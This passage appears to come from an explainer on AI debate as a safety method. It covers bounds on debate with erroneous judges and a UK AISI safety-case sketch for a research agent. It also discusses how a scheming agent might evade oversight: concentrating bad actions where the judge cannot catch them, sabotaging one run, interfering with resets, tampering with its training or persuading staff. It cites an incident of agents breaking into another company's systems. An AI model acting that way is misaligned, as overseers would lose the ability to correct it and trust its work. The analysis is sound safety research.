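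Lechner and colleagues also give a method that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. It runs 4k copies of the best learner and answers with the majority, but each time only one randomly chosen copy argues and receives the verdict. The k wrong verdicts can therefore mislead at most k copies. When the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, so at least k of them have never received a wrong verdict. The verdict has at least a one-in-four chance of going to one of those copies. Each of them can make only d mistakes, so the average total is at most 4 × 4k × d = 16kd.

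The lower bound describes a bad case, in which an adversary corrupts the verdicts that matter most. Judge errors may do less harm in many real problems, and the DeepMind policy did improve with an imperfect judge. But a systematic error has much the same effect as this adversary, because the judge rejects the same sound argument every time. Frequent random errors can also stop the debaters from learning anything. In another of the paper's examples, three quarters of all possible arguments lead the judge to the right answer. If a random third of the verdicts are replaced with wrong ones, right and wrong verdicts become equally common.

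### A safety case built on debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. UK AISI sketches one for an AI agent that does research for its developer. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours, equivalent to one or two weeks of human work, and sends back a paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. The argument has four main claims, and the table shows UK AISI's support for each part.

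| Main claim | Part of the claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | Efficient models that play this way exist | Theorem |
| | Training has settled | Measurement of rewards and a check that outputs look reasonable |
| | It has settled at the global equilibrium | Weak theoretical evidence from simpler games, and no exploration guarantee yet |
| At that equilibrium, the agent rarely errs | Debate gives nearly the same answers as a search of every possible argument | Theorem |
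| | That search would find the truth | Theoretical arguments, trial debates with people and tests of the simulated judge |
| | Small errors don't change its result | None yet |
| The error rate stays low in use | Training continues during deployment | Evidence that the developer has set it up correctly |
| A low error rate is enough for safety | Serious harm would take many bad actions | Threat modelling and a calculation |

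Theorems support two of the eight parts. UK AISI expected both to come from prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished. Its main theorem later needed correcting. The trial debates are limited, as usual, to questions with known answers.

UK AISI concludes that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques". It presents the sketch mainly as a way to identify missing research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for justifying a system after its developers have built it. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to decide how to reduce its hazards.

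### A low average and a single disaster

If the first three claims hold and the agent gets 99% of its actions right, its safety still depends on how much harm the other 1% can do. UK AISI assumes, as a worst case, that the agent is a competent schemer and makes its errors where the judge can't catch them. It therefore restricts the argument to *low-stakes* settings, where a few bad decisions can do only limited damage before further training corrects the agent.

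If an agent with a 1% error rate takes 1,000 actions in a run, it will take about ten bad ones on average. If sabotaging a research paper requires 50, ten may be tolerable. But a scheming agent could behave perfectly in four runs and take 50 bad actions in the fifth, and its average error rate would still be 1%. The calculation therefore needs a limit on errors within each run. UK AISI relies on continued training and the regular resets to prevent the agent from concentrating its errors in this way, but acknowledges that the agent might interfere with the resets or that separate copies might coordinate without communicating.

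When one bad action can cause a disaster, even a much lower rate is dangerous. An agent that errs once in 10,000 actions has a 9.5% chance of at least one error in a run of 1,000 actions, and over 100 such runs an error is almost certain. UK AISI says its argument fails in such settings. Continued training can't help after an irreversible mistake, so the developer would need other evidence that the agent won't behave differently once it is in use.

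A guarantee for each question would help more here than one that holds only on average. In Li and colleagues' protocol, a dishonest agent gains nothing by saving its lies for the most important questions, because each lie faces the same minimum chance of detection. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, about 14,000 runs reduce a false claim's chance of going undetected to one in a million. The protocol still needs a correct judge and a stable argument.

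The low-stakes setting is an assumption. A member of the UK AISI team agreed that this assumption was the weakest part of the sketch, in reply to a commenter who expected the agents to talk their way out. An agent might persuade staff to relax the rules, or it might tamper with its own continued training. Lechner and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, as a practical example of how hard it is to keep capable AI systems acting in people's interests.
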